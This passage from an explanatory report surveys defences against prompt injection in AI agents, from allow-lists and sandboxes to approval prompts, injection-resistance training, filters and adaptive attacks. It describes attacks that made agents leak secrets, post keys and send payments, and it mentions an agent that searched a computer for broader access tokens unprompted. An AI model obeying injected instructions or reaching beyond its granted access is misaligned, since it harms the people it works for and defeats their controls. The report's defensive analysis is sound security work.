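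It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker used the employee's permissions and Copilot retrieved only what the employee was allowed to see. It also would not protect the salary review, since the clerk technically has permission to open it. Microsoft lets customers put sensitivity labels on files and keep Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. This can protect a file whose permissions are too broad, if someone has labelled it.

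Reddy and Gujral suggest going further by separating internal and external sources and using external ones only when the user asks for them. That could work for an assistant that answers questions about company policy, but it does little for the accounts assistant, which has to read suppliers' emails alongside their contracts. The manufacturer could still limit each task to one supplier, so that an email from the steel supplier could expose that supplier's contract but no other.

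Passwords and access keys are easier to protect because the model rarely needs to see them. The vendor's code can hold the payment system's password and add it after the model has produced the tool call. Anthropic applies the same idea to the sandbox, the restricted space in which an agent runs. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This holds whether an attacker, a user or the model itself would have caused the leak. Forkast describes a test in which the harmful instruction came through the user, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. It could not have done so if the credentials had been stored out of its reach.

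The same precaution would have helped with the coding assistant, which could read live passwords only because they were on the machine where it was working. But this precaution cannot protect information that the task requires. The accounts assistant, for example, has to see the steel supplier's prices to compare them with the invoice.

### Closing the ways out

Some safeguards only make a leak less likely, while others rule out a particular route. A classifier that looks for injected instructions is of the first kind, and Anthropic accepts that any such defence will miss some attacks. Code that blocks outside images from loading is of the second kind, because it closes that route even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Microsoft prefers guarantees of this kind where it can get them.

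Blocking remote images is one of the easiest safeguards to adopt. The application that displays the reply loads no outside images, or only those from a short list of sites. Microsoft blocked a route that leaked data through images in its products after a report from Rehberger, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Users lose some images, and data can still leave by other routes. Any exception also needs checking, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through one.

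A destination allow-list applies the same principle to everything the agent sends. Code outside the model compares each address with a list and refuses any that aren't on it, without reading the content. For example, the accounts assistant could email only the addresses in the suppliers' records. That would block emails to a stranger, but the assistant could still send one supplier's prices to another, because both are on the list. To prevent that, the code would also have to match the recipient to the contract. An agent that researches companies on the open web can't work from a short list.

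Output scanning software reads whatever the agent is about to send or display, and blocks anything that looks like a password, a bank account number or other sensitive data. It doesn't need a list of destinations, and it is good at catching careless mistakes. But it can miss a supplier's price per tonne, which looks like any other number, and a model following an attacker's instructions can disguise a secret before sending it.

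### The "Framing Gap" study

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested several of these safeguards on the same kind of leak. They gave an agent a made-up secret, a rule against disclosing it, and a web page to summarise. The agent could use a tool to send data to an address, but the tool only recorded the attempt. Each trial used a clean page and a page with an injected instruction. An attack counted as a success only if the agent leaked the secret with the injected page but not with the clean one.

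Rahman and Kim first tried ten types of openly worded attack on six models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, never leaked the secret. The leak rates for the other five ranged from 10% for GPT-4o mini to 26% for Mistral 7B. They then reworded the attack so that sending the secret seemed a routine part of the task. GPT-4o's leak rate rose to 40%, GPT-4o mini's to 62.5% and Gemma 2's from 22% to 86%. Only Mistral 7B's rate barely changed, rising to 27.5%.

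The averages combine wordings with very different success rates. One type of attack on GPT-4o worked between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the wording. Rahman and Kim calculated that an attacker who tried three of their wordings for it would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing an effective new approach was much harder, and all thirteen attempts failed. Rates also varied between runs, with GPT-4o's falling from 40% to 32% when they repeated the same test.

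Instructing GPT-4o not to disclose a secret made little difference. It leaked the secret in 32% of trials with the instruction and 38% without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. A vendor that relies on a line in the system prompt such as "keep this confidential" has therefore given very little evidence that its system protects sensitive information.

| Safeguard | Leak rate under the reworded attacks | Condition or weakness |
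|---|---|---|
| Destination allow-list | 0% | The agent must not need to send data anywhere else |
| One part of the agent reads the page and another chooses the tool call | 0% | The choice of tool call must not depend on what the page contains |
| Very broad confidentiality rule | 0% | The rate was 49% when the rule named specific behaviours but had no catch-all |
| Scanning outgoing data for the secret | 0% for forms the scanner could recognise | The rate was 33% for a set of disguises it had not been built to recognise |
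| SecAlign, a published method of training models to resist injection | 32.5% | It did stop the simpler kind of injection it was designed for |

The first zero follows logically, because if code refuses every address except one, the agent cannot send the secret to any other, however persuasive the web page is. This result is therefore the most likely to hold for newer models. But Rahman and Kim assumed that the approved address was safe. In the Cowork case, the approved address also led to the attacker's account, so an allow-list like theirs would have let the file through.

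The split agent's zero leak rate was measured on a different, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which leaked in 21% of trials without any defence. One part of the agent read the page, and a separate part held the secret. The agent still produced a usable summary in nine of ten trials. Rahman and Kim are inconsistent about the openly worded attacks, reporting no leaks in 100 trials in one place and one leak in another. They also expect splitting the agent to have greater drawbacks for tasks where it has to read something before it can decide what to do, as the accounts assistant does with invoices.

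Scanning did worst when the secret was disguised, which is what an attacker would be most likely to try. When the attack made GPT-4o disguise the secret, a simple scanner that looked for the exact text reduced leaks only from 57% to 50%. An improved version caught all the disguises that Rahman and Kim had prepared it for, but it always missed one that they had held back. Information-flow control avoids this problem because it tracks where data came from and doesn't have to recognise the secret by its appearance.

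They also tried 48 attacks on the ChatGPT product. None succeeded, although similar attacks had worked on GPT-4o when used directly on the model. They could not tell which part of the product explained the difference, and they tested only whether the secret appeared in the reply.

Each of these agents made one decision and then stopped. A real agent can try again after a refusal or send a secret in several pieces, but Rahman and Kim did not test either behaviour. The secret was a distinctive string with no legitimate use in the task, which makes it easier to spot than a price or a name. The models are also no longer current.

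### Lockdown Mode

Some providers now group these restrictions into a single setting. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal and self-service business accounts in June. The optional setting limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current version of the mode lets ChatGPT browse only saved copies of web pages, so it makes no live request that a site's owner could read. ChatGPT cannot show images in ordinary replies or download files for analysis. Deep Research and agent mode are off, and users cannot give network access to code written in the Canvas editor. Users can still upload files, and memory and conversation sharing work as before. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it does not protect programmers who use Codex.

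Injected instructions can still arrive in an uploaded file or a saved web page and make an answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak, and mentions connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point had found a way around the mode through a preview feature, and that OpenAI had then fixed the problem on its servers.

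Willison (2026) points out that if customers need a special mode for strong protection, ChatGPT's default settings do not provide it. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, has said that the mode is not meant for everyone and that the loss of features is worthwhile for people at higher risk. A company that handles suppliers' bank details could reasonably consider itself at higher risk.

For companies, most of the remaining risk lies in connected apps. On personal and self-service business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and app actions that change something, where these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically turn off every app, and the administrator has to decide which ones stay on. OpenAI advises against enabling any app the company does not trust, and against letting a trusted app write or send anything if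 an attacker might be able to see the result. An assistant that can email any address could email an attacker, so an administrator who follows this advice would have to remove the "send email" tool or restrict who can receive its messages.

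## How injected text leads to unauthorised tool calls, and what limits them

If the "send email" tool were removed, the accounts assistant could still pay £20,000 to any account. The assistant already has working credentials for the payment system, so an attacker only has to get it to make the request, without stealing a password or finding a bug in the system's software.

A program in this position is a confused deputy, the comparison David C preferred for prompt injection. The payment software checks that the credentials are valid and allow a payment of this size, and both checks pass. Nothing in the request shows that the account number came from a stranger's email, so the software pays and logs a normal payment by an authorised system.

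*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treats this as a confusion between what induces an action and what authorises it. An agent often has to act on outside text. When the clerk asks the assistant to pay the steel supplier's invoice, for example, the amount and invoice number have to come from the supplier's email. The email may supply details for that task, but it cannot authorise a payment or recipient the clerk didn't request. A defence that ignored all outside text would stop the assistant from paying the invoice, while one that checked only credentials would let the attacker's payment through.

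### An extra payment or a changed account number

An attacker can use injected text to add a tool call to a task. For example, an assistant that a clerk has asked to pay a steel supplier might make that payment, then schedule a second one to the attacker. Fairly crude controls can catch this because the task doesn't require the second call. The vendor's software could allow only one payment per request, for example, or withhold the payment tool from tasks that only involve reading.

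An attacker can also change an argument without changing the sequence of calls, as the testers' email did when it got their account number into the payee field. The manufacturer can't withhold the payment tool, because the task needs it, and counting payments wouldn't detect the change. A safeguard therefore has to check the account number itself.

A product can have good protection against added calls and almost none against altered arguments, so a buyer should ask for tests of both.

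### Coding agents that gave away their keys

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. On a public project, outsiders can usually propose a change (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). Some projects use AI agents to respond to these automatically. The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary computer for each job and often gives it keys to other services.

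Security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, hijacked three such agents by placing instructions in text the agents were built to read. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describe the attacks.

| Agent | Where the instructions were | What the agent exposed | How the vendor responded |
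|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Its Anthropic key, with GitHub tokens and other secrets on the same computer also within reach | Blocked one tool and updated its documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Its own Google key | Added instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent (GitHub belongs to Microsoft) | A comment in an issue that people could not see on the page | Secrets on the computer where it ran | Classed the problem as a known limitation of the architecture |

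Anthropic's and Google's agents could start work as soon as the injected text appeared, while Copilot needed someone on the project to assign it the issue. The agents then leaked the keys through GitHub, in places such as public comments. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have helped, because the agents were supposed to post on GitHub.

Guan blames the architecture, which gives an agent powerful tools and secrets in the same place it processes text from strangers. The fixes do little to change that. Google's agent kept the same tools, and Anthropic removed one tool instead of granting only the tools a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still works in principle, but had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

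Neither outlet names a victim of these three attacks, but Microsoft has observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories that use AI agents from several vendors.

### Identities, credentials and default permissions

If the accounts assistant works under the clerk's login, it can do whatever the clerk can do. A separate identity lets the manufacturer give the assistant fewer permissions, find its actions in the logs, and switch it off without locking out the clerk. But checking that identity won't stop a hijacked assistant, because the identity is still valid. Microsoft advises giving each automated workflow its own key and watching for keys used from new internet addresses or to call services the workflow has never called. These alerts could reveal a thief using a stolen key elsewhere, but not a hijacked assistant paying the wrong supplier through the usual payment system.

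Short-lived credentials reduce the value of what an agent leaks. A key posted in a public GitHub comment works until it expires or somebody cancels it. Narrow credentials limit the damage until then, and the payment system could issue one valid only for a single payment to a single supplier. A hijacked assistant can still misuse any credential it holds during the task. An agent may also look for one with more access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens, with no attacker involved. A narrow credential therefore offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one.

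With a read-only default, the assistant can look things up but needs further permission to change anything. This stops unauthorised payments and deletions, but not leaks, which may only require reading a file and loading a web page.

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, the standard that lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password. The assistant receives a token for a particular tool server, and the token carries a list of permissions called scopes. The payment system can refuse a call outside those scopes, but scopes tend to be broad. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people label the actions that 120 MCP tools could take. Sorting the tools by broad read, write and admin scopes reproduced the full set of labels for only 16.7% of them, while a language model that read the tools'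 descriptions did so for 72.5%. A "write" scope on the payment system might cover both saving a draft and sending £20,000, and it would allow either action whether the clerk or an email had prompted the call.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox contains the damage if a hijacked coding agent runs a destructive command inside it. Anthropic considers its sandbox safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

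A sandbox also restricts only the tools that run inside it. In April 2026 Microsoft reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code agent for GitHub. The tool that ran commands could use a sandbox with the credentials removed, but the tool that read files ran outside the sandbox and could read the agent's key. Anthropic fixed the flaw within a week by blocking access to the sensitive files. A buyer who asks whether a product has a sandbox should also ask which tools run outside it.

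The accounts assistant's payment tool has to be one of them. Its purpose is to change something in the outside world, so a sandbox can't make it safe.

### Caps, argument checks and undoing mistakes

The assistant's £20,000 limit applies to each payment. Ten payments of £19,000 would pass and cost the manufacturer £190,000, so the assistant also needs caps on the daily total and the number of payments. Caps limit losses but don't prevent them, and they don't stop a payment of the expected amount from going to the wrong account.

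A cap must also be enforced in code, where the model can't change it. The Next Web reports that attackers altered an AI purchasing agent's stored memory to raise its limit from $10,000 to $500,000, and that the agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The article identifies neither the company nor the investigators, so it is weak evidence that the attack happened, but payment software that enforced the original limit would have blocked those orders whatever was in the agent's memory.

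The most direct way to catch a changed account number is to compare the payee with the supplier's record. This check fails if the assistant can update the record, because an injected instruction could change the bank details first and then request the payment. The manufacturer should prevent the assistant from changing bank details and have a person confirm any change by phoning a number already on file. Free-text fields are harder to check, because code can't easily tell whether a payment reference contains another supplier's prices.

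Some actions are easy to undo. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files within a project without a separate safety check, partly because programmers can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. The manufacturer could get a similar benefit by saving emails as drafts and holding payments until the next morning, though somebody would still have to notice the mistake in time. A leak can't be undone once an outsider has read the price list.

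*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) combines these ideas into a gate that sorts actions by how easily they can be reversed and how much harm they could do. Code always refuses the dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Protection in those remaining cases depends on what the person decides.

### What people do when asked to approve

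Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by approving the command, and Anthropic published the result to justify asking its users for permission less often. An accounts clerk might well do better, but the fall over a session is more worrying for a company that plans to have one clerk approve payments all day.

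Yan got better, though still poor, results from 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. No attacker was involved. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and 88% allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to about a third.

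Yan's requests stated in plain language what the assistant was about to do, including any recipient or amount. That may have helped, but the people and tasks were too different from Anthropic's for a fair comparison. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also suggests that wording matters. It examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

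Letting users write their own rules did not help in Yan's study. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Yan recruited this group only partly at random, so the exact rate is less certain. In another group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It flagged all seven that went beyond the task, but people still approved 46% of them.

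Vendors sometimes offer to stop asking for approval after a user has approved the same action several times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. It also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

Users may consider each approval request more carefully if they receive fewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let agents act freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would cross its boundary. Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them, although they may be rejecting bad engineering more often than danger. Plan approval is a poor defence against altered tool-call arguments,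 because a user could reasonably approve "Pay the steel supplier's invoice" without seeing the account number.

For the manufacturer, a sensible approval request would appear only for unusual payments and would show the payee's account beside the one on record. If the two differ, the clerk has a reason to question the payment.

### Letting a model approve

Some vendors now use another model for much of this approval work. Claude Code's auto mode, which does this, became the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November, while automated scripts and a configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

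Some actions, such as reading files, skip the check. For the rest, a model compares the proposed tool call with the user's messages and either allows or blocks it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and all tool outputs from this model's input, so a malicious email can't influence the model directly and a hijacked agent can't persuade it to allow an action. But the model also can't tell where the values in a tool call came from. If a clerk requests a payment without typing the account number, a check of this kind has no good way to tell the supplier's account from the attacker's.

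When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the feature blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In the later test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

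Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without the auto mode check, attacks on the same models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, so there were very few for the check to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more useful for judging this kind of safeguard. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and in 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was used. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published these figures.

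Less of the evidence is independent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Yan notes that in tests of this kind, automated permission systems have missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. The title of *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to state explicitly what the agent is authorised to do. The clerk could name the supplier, the invoice and the account on record, which would give a checking model more to compare the agent's actions with than "sort out the steel bill".

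That paper scores a checker on its miss rate, the share of out-of-scope actions it approves, and its false-block rate, the share of authorised actions it blocks. Buyers should ask for both, because a checker can achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking everything. Anthropic recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and a payment to a new account seems comparable for an accounts department.

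### Checking each call against the task

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a stricter check, called SARA, which sits between an agent and its tools.

1. SARA turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, such as one payment to the steel supplier, with any values the user stated.
2. A model examines each tool output separately and records any action it urges, including the values it supplies. SARA doesn't treat the text as malicious, but it reviews later calls more strictly.
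3. When the agent then proposes a call that would change something, SARA checks that the request covers it and that it follows from earlier approved steps. Each argument also needs a legitimate source, either the user's request or the result of an approved call.
4. If any of these checks fails, SARA rejects the call and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try another way.

An account number that first appeared in an outside instruction doesn't become legitimate when it reappears later. Without this rule, an attacker could benefit once the assistant copied the number into its notes, because it would then look like the assistant's own information.

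The researchers ran 8,730 attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of simulated tasks such as banking, office work and shopping. They also ran the same tasks without attacks to measure how much SARA reduced usefulness.

| Model and test | Attack success rate, without and with SARA | Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without and with SARA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 15.8%, 0.06% | 72.5%, 66.7% |
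| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 16.1%, 0.17% | 65.0%, 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.3%, 0.62% | 87.7%, 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.9%, 0.63% | 79.0%, 67.1% |

SARA therefore reduced the share of tasks completed by 6 to 12 percentage points. The drop was larger on AgentDyn, where the agent has to discover more of what it needs while working, much as the accounts assistant does. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed. CaMeL, a design that separates the agent's plan from untrusted data, had a lower attack success rate than SARA in three of the four settings but reduced task completion by 16 to 40 points.

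When SARA could no longer reject a call because of its arguments, the attack success rate with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.06% to 2.49% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 2.73% on AgentDyn, while the agent completed about three percentage points more of its ordinary tasks. Checking arguments thus provides much of SARA's protection but also causes some of the loss in ordinary task completion.

These attack rates probably understate the risk. The researchers used four fixed styles of attack and did not revise them to get around SARA, and the models they tested are old and cheap. SARA also relies on language models for its judgements, which an attacker might learn to mislead. More seriously for the manufacturer, the strict review begins only after text urges an action. An email that only states false bank details might never trigger it, and the researchers excluded attacks that rely on false data.

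Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested a different kind of check on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They installed it on a real virtual machine, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance, and made 169 attacks on each of five models. The goals included stealing private files, switching off a firewall and sending cryptocurrency.

Without the added defence, the attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.3-Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 in between. Every attack through a group chat worked on every model, because OpenClaw's software gave messages from anyone in the group the same role as the user's own requests. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6 came this way, so a better model would not have solved most of the problem.

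A model that approves actions based on the user's messages could fail for the same reason. *Ajar* (2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every test call when the instructions were placed in the user's input. This is reasonable if the user wrote those instructions, but the defence then depends partly on the software correctly labelling who wrote each message.

Zhao and colleagues next added a filter for suspicious wording and, more importantly, a policy check on each tool call. The policy is ordinary code that uses the tool, its arguments and any filter warnings to determine whether to allow the call, block it or send it to a person. They wrote seven extra rules to protect resources such as the wallet. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero.

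The researchers measured lost usefulness by counting interruptions. Over 123 ordinary tasks, the policy sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one, interrupting about 1% of calls. The rate could be higher elsewhere, because their extra rules did not cover many of the tools those tasks used. They also wrote the rules with these particular attacks in mind, and they warn against treating the result as general protection.

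In reporting zero, Zhao and colleagues also counted attacks as stopped when the policy sent them to a person for approval. If that person clicks "approve", as most of Anthropic's testers did, the attack succeeds.

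## Training models to ignore injected instructions, and filtering what they read

If the accounts assistant's model treated a supplier's email only as information about an invoice, an instruction hidden in it would have no effect. Model providers try to train models to do this, and application vendors can also mark and filter what the models read. All these defences depend on a model judging text correctly, so they can make a wrong payment less likely but cannot rule one out.

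### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Instruction-hierarchy training, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), teaches a model to rank the sources of text in its context window. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool outputs. The model learns to follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflict with them. For example, if a clerk asks for a payment to the steel supplier and an email contains an order to pay somebody else, the model should pay the supplier and ignore the order in the email.

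The ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies where each piece of text came from. A model that had learned the ranking perfectly could still follow instructions in a malicious email if it misidentified the email as the clerk's request. Ye and colleagues measured this confusion. OpenAI uses this training alongside automated monitoring and approval prompts, according to dig.watch's *Inside OpenAI’s battle to protect AI from prompt injection attacks*.

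SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, which contains a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. One answer does what the user asked, and the other obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign applies the method to larger models. An earlier method, StruQ, puts a reserved separator between instructions and data, then trains the model to ignore commands in the data.

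Only a company that can change the model's weights can use these methods. The vendor of the accounts assistant pays for access to another company's model, so it has to rely on the provider's training unless the provider sells a fine-tuning service.

Spotlighting needs no training, so the vendor can add it without the provider's help. Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In the simplest version, software puts special markers around a retrieved document before it enters the context window, and the prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as data. Any injected instruction remains in the document, so the defence depends on the model following the prompt.

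### AgentDojo, the shared test bed

Many papers on these defences report results from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks: 16 in banking, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in office work. The agent gets tools for reading and changing simulated emails, files and accounts.

Each AgentDojo attack pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and places an injected instruction in something a tool will return. Code checks the agent's tool calls and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal, or both. In a recent version, each of the 40 office tasks is paired with 14 attacker goals, so office work accounts for 560 of the 949 attacks.

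This produces three scores: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The first two measure usefulness, and a buyer needs them because an agent can block every attack by doing nothing. For example, in *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that lets an agent use only the tools it seems to need. With the model Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6% of ordinary tasks, down from 86%.

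AgentDojo's standard attacks are public and fixed, and He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AttriGuard* that recent models were trained on similar attacks. AgentDojo also mostly tests for tool calls the user never wanted, so it provides weaker evidence about attacks that alter the arguments of a legitimate call.

On these fixed attacks, spotlighting helped only a little. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested the version that puts markers around the text. Against the strongest of their three attacks, the markers reduced the success rate from 26% to 23% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22% to 13% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 30% to 25% on Qwen3 32B. When Zhang and colleagues tried markers on GPT-4o, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 33% to 49%. Hines and colleagues also proposed marking the text throughout, which these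 tests did not cover.

Preference training did much better. He and colleagues found that on Llama 3 8B, a small model, SecAlign cut the success rates of two types of attack from 11% and 17% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 35% to 24%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, Meta SecAlign cut the attack success rates from 22% and 19% to below 1%, and task completion rose from 60% to 78%. He and colleagues say most of that rise came from the training fixing formatting mistakes in the model's tool calls, so it doesn't show that resisting injections makes an agent more useful. SecAlign also did far worse against the reworded attacks that Rahman and Kim tried.

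### Filters, and how many alarms are real

A filter usually relies on a classifier, a small model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injected instruction. If the score is above the vendor's threshold, software can reject the text, delete the suspicious passage or warn the main model. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering Claude's context window, including hidden text and manipulated images, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack.

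Filters can also scan the model's output, such as a reply or a proposed tool call, or compare the agent's activity across two runs. MELON, a published defence, runs the agent a second time with the clerk's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent still proposes the same payment without the clerk's request, the email probably caused it.

An accurate filter can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious documents are rare. Suppose a company scans 100,000 documents a day, ten of which contain an injected instruction, with a filter that detects 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day the filter would flag about 1,000 harmless documents and about ten malicious ones.

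| | Documents a day | Share flagged | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 1% | 999.9 |

Each day, the filter catches about ten malicious documents and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 100 is real. At two minutes per alarm, review would take about 34 hours of work a day, and the filter would still miss one malicious document every ten days on average. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,000.

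Responding to alerts automatically avoids the work of reviewing them, but each false alarm can then spoil a task. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier based on the DeBERTa language model that wrongly interfered with 61% to 65% of ordinary tasks. With the classifier in place, GPT-4o completed 41% of ordinary tasks instead of 78%. An agent may read many documents for one task, so the chance of a false alarm can be much higher per task than per document. If an agent reads 20 documents per task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of its tasks will have at least one.

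He et al. found that an ordinary language model prompted to delete injected instructions from retrieved text could outperform most specialised classifiers. The attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 17% to 0.5%, and task completion fell from 58% to 54%. The extra model call nearly doubled the average time per task, from 11 to 21 seconds.

### When the attacker can revise the attack

Most of these results come from tests with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises after seeing how the defence responds. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Ten of the defences were aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack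 the rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%. They succeeded 71% of the time against the classifier PIGuard and more than 90% of the time against the other three classifiers, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. Adding more filters did not solve the problem. Attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

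If attackers learn to evade the filter nine times in ten, the company scanning 100,000 documents will catch one malicious document a day and still get about 1,000 false alarms.

The tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on the classifiers used the classifier's confidence score to guide the next attempt. A criminal who emails the manufacturer doesn't see that score. But security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows a system's design, because a defence that relies on a secret design may fail once somebody learns it.

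The attacker's resources affect the result. He et al. adapted the same attack method but limited it to 200 tries per case. Their success rate against Meta SecAlign was 25%, compared with 96% in the original study. They also used a different sample of tasks, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. A success rate for adaptive attacks is of little use to a buyer unless the vendor also states how many tries the attacker had.

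Defenders of training and filters reply that security measures can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. In December 2025 OpenAI argued that finding and fixing weaknesses faster could make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were crude, so a filter that removes those is useful even if an expert can beat it.

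The argument is weaker if the attacker can practise easily. A study by He and colleagues counted how many tries each successful attack took. Against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, half the successes took fewer than five tries. Against the method that prompts a model to delete injections, the median was about 22 on Gemini and 65 on Llama 3.3 70B. These counts leave out attacks that never worked, so they understate the difficulty, but a program can make 65 tries quickly.

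An attacker also doesn't have to make its attempts on the victim's system. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real machine's agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. A criminal could likewise practise on their own subscription to the accounts assistant before emailing the manufacturer.

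### Testing what caused a tool call

Some newer defences rely less on recognising malicious text. They limit what the agent receives from a tool, or test whether an action resulted from the user's request or from the retrieved text.

Yu and colleagues published Tool Result Parsing in January 2026. It exploits the fact that tools often return more than an agent needs.

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model lists the data it expects, the format each item should have and any limits on its value.
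2. After the tool returns a result, the model extracts only those items. If the assistant needs an invoice's amount and due date, for example, the rest of the email never reaches it.
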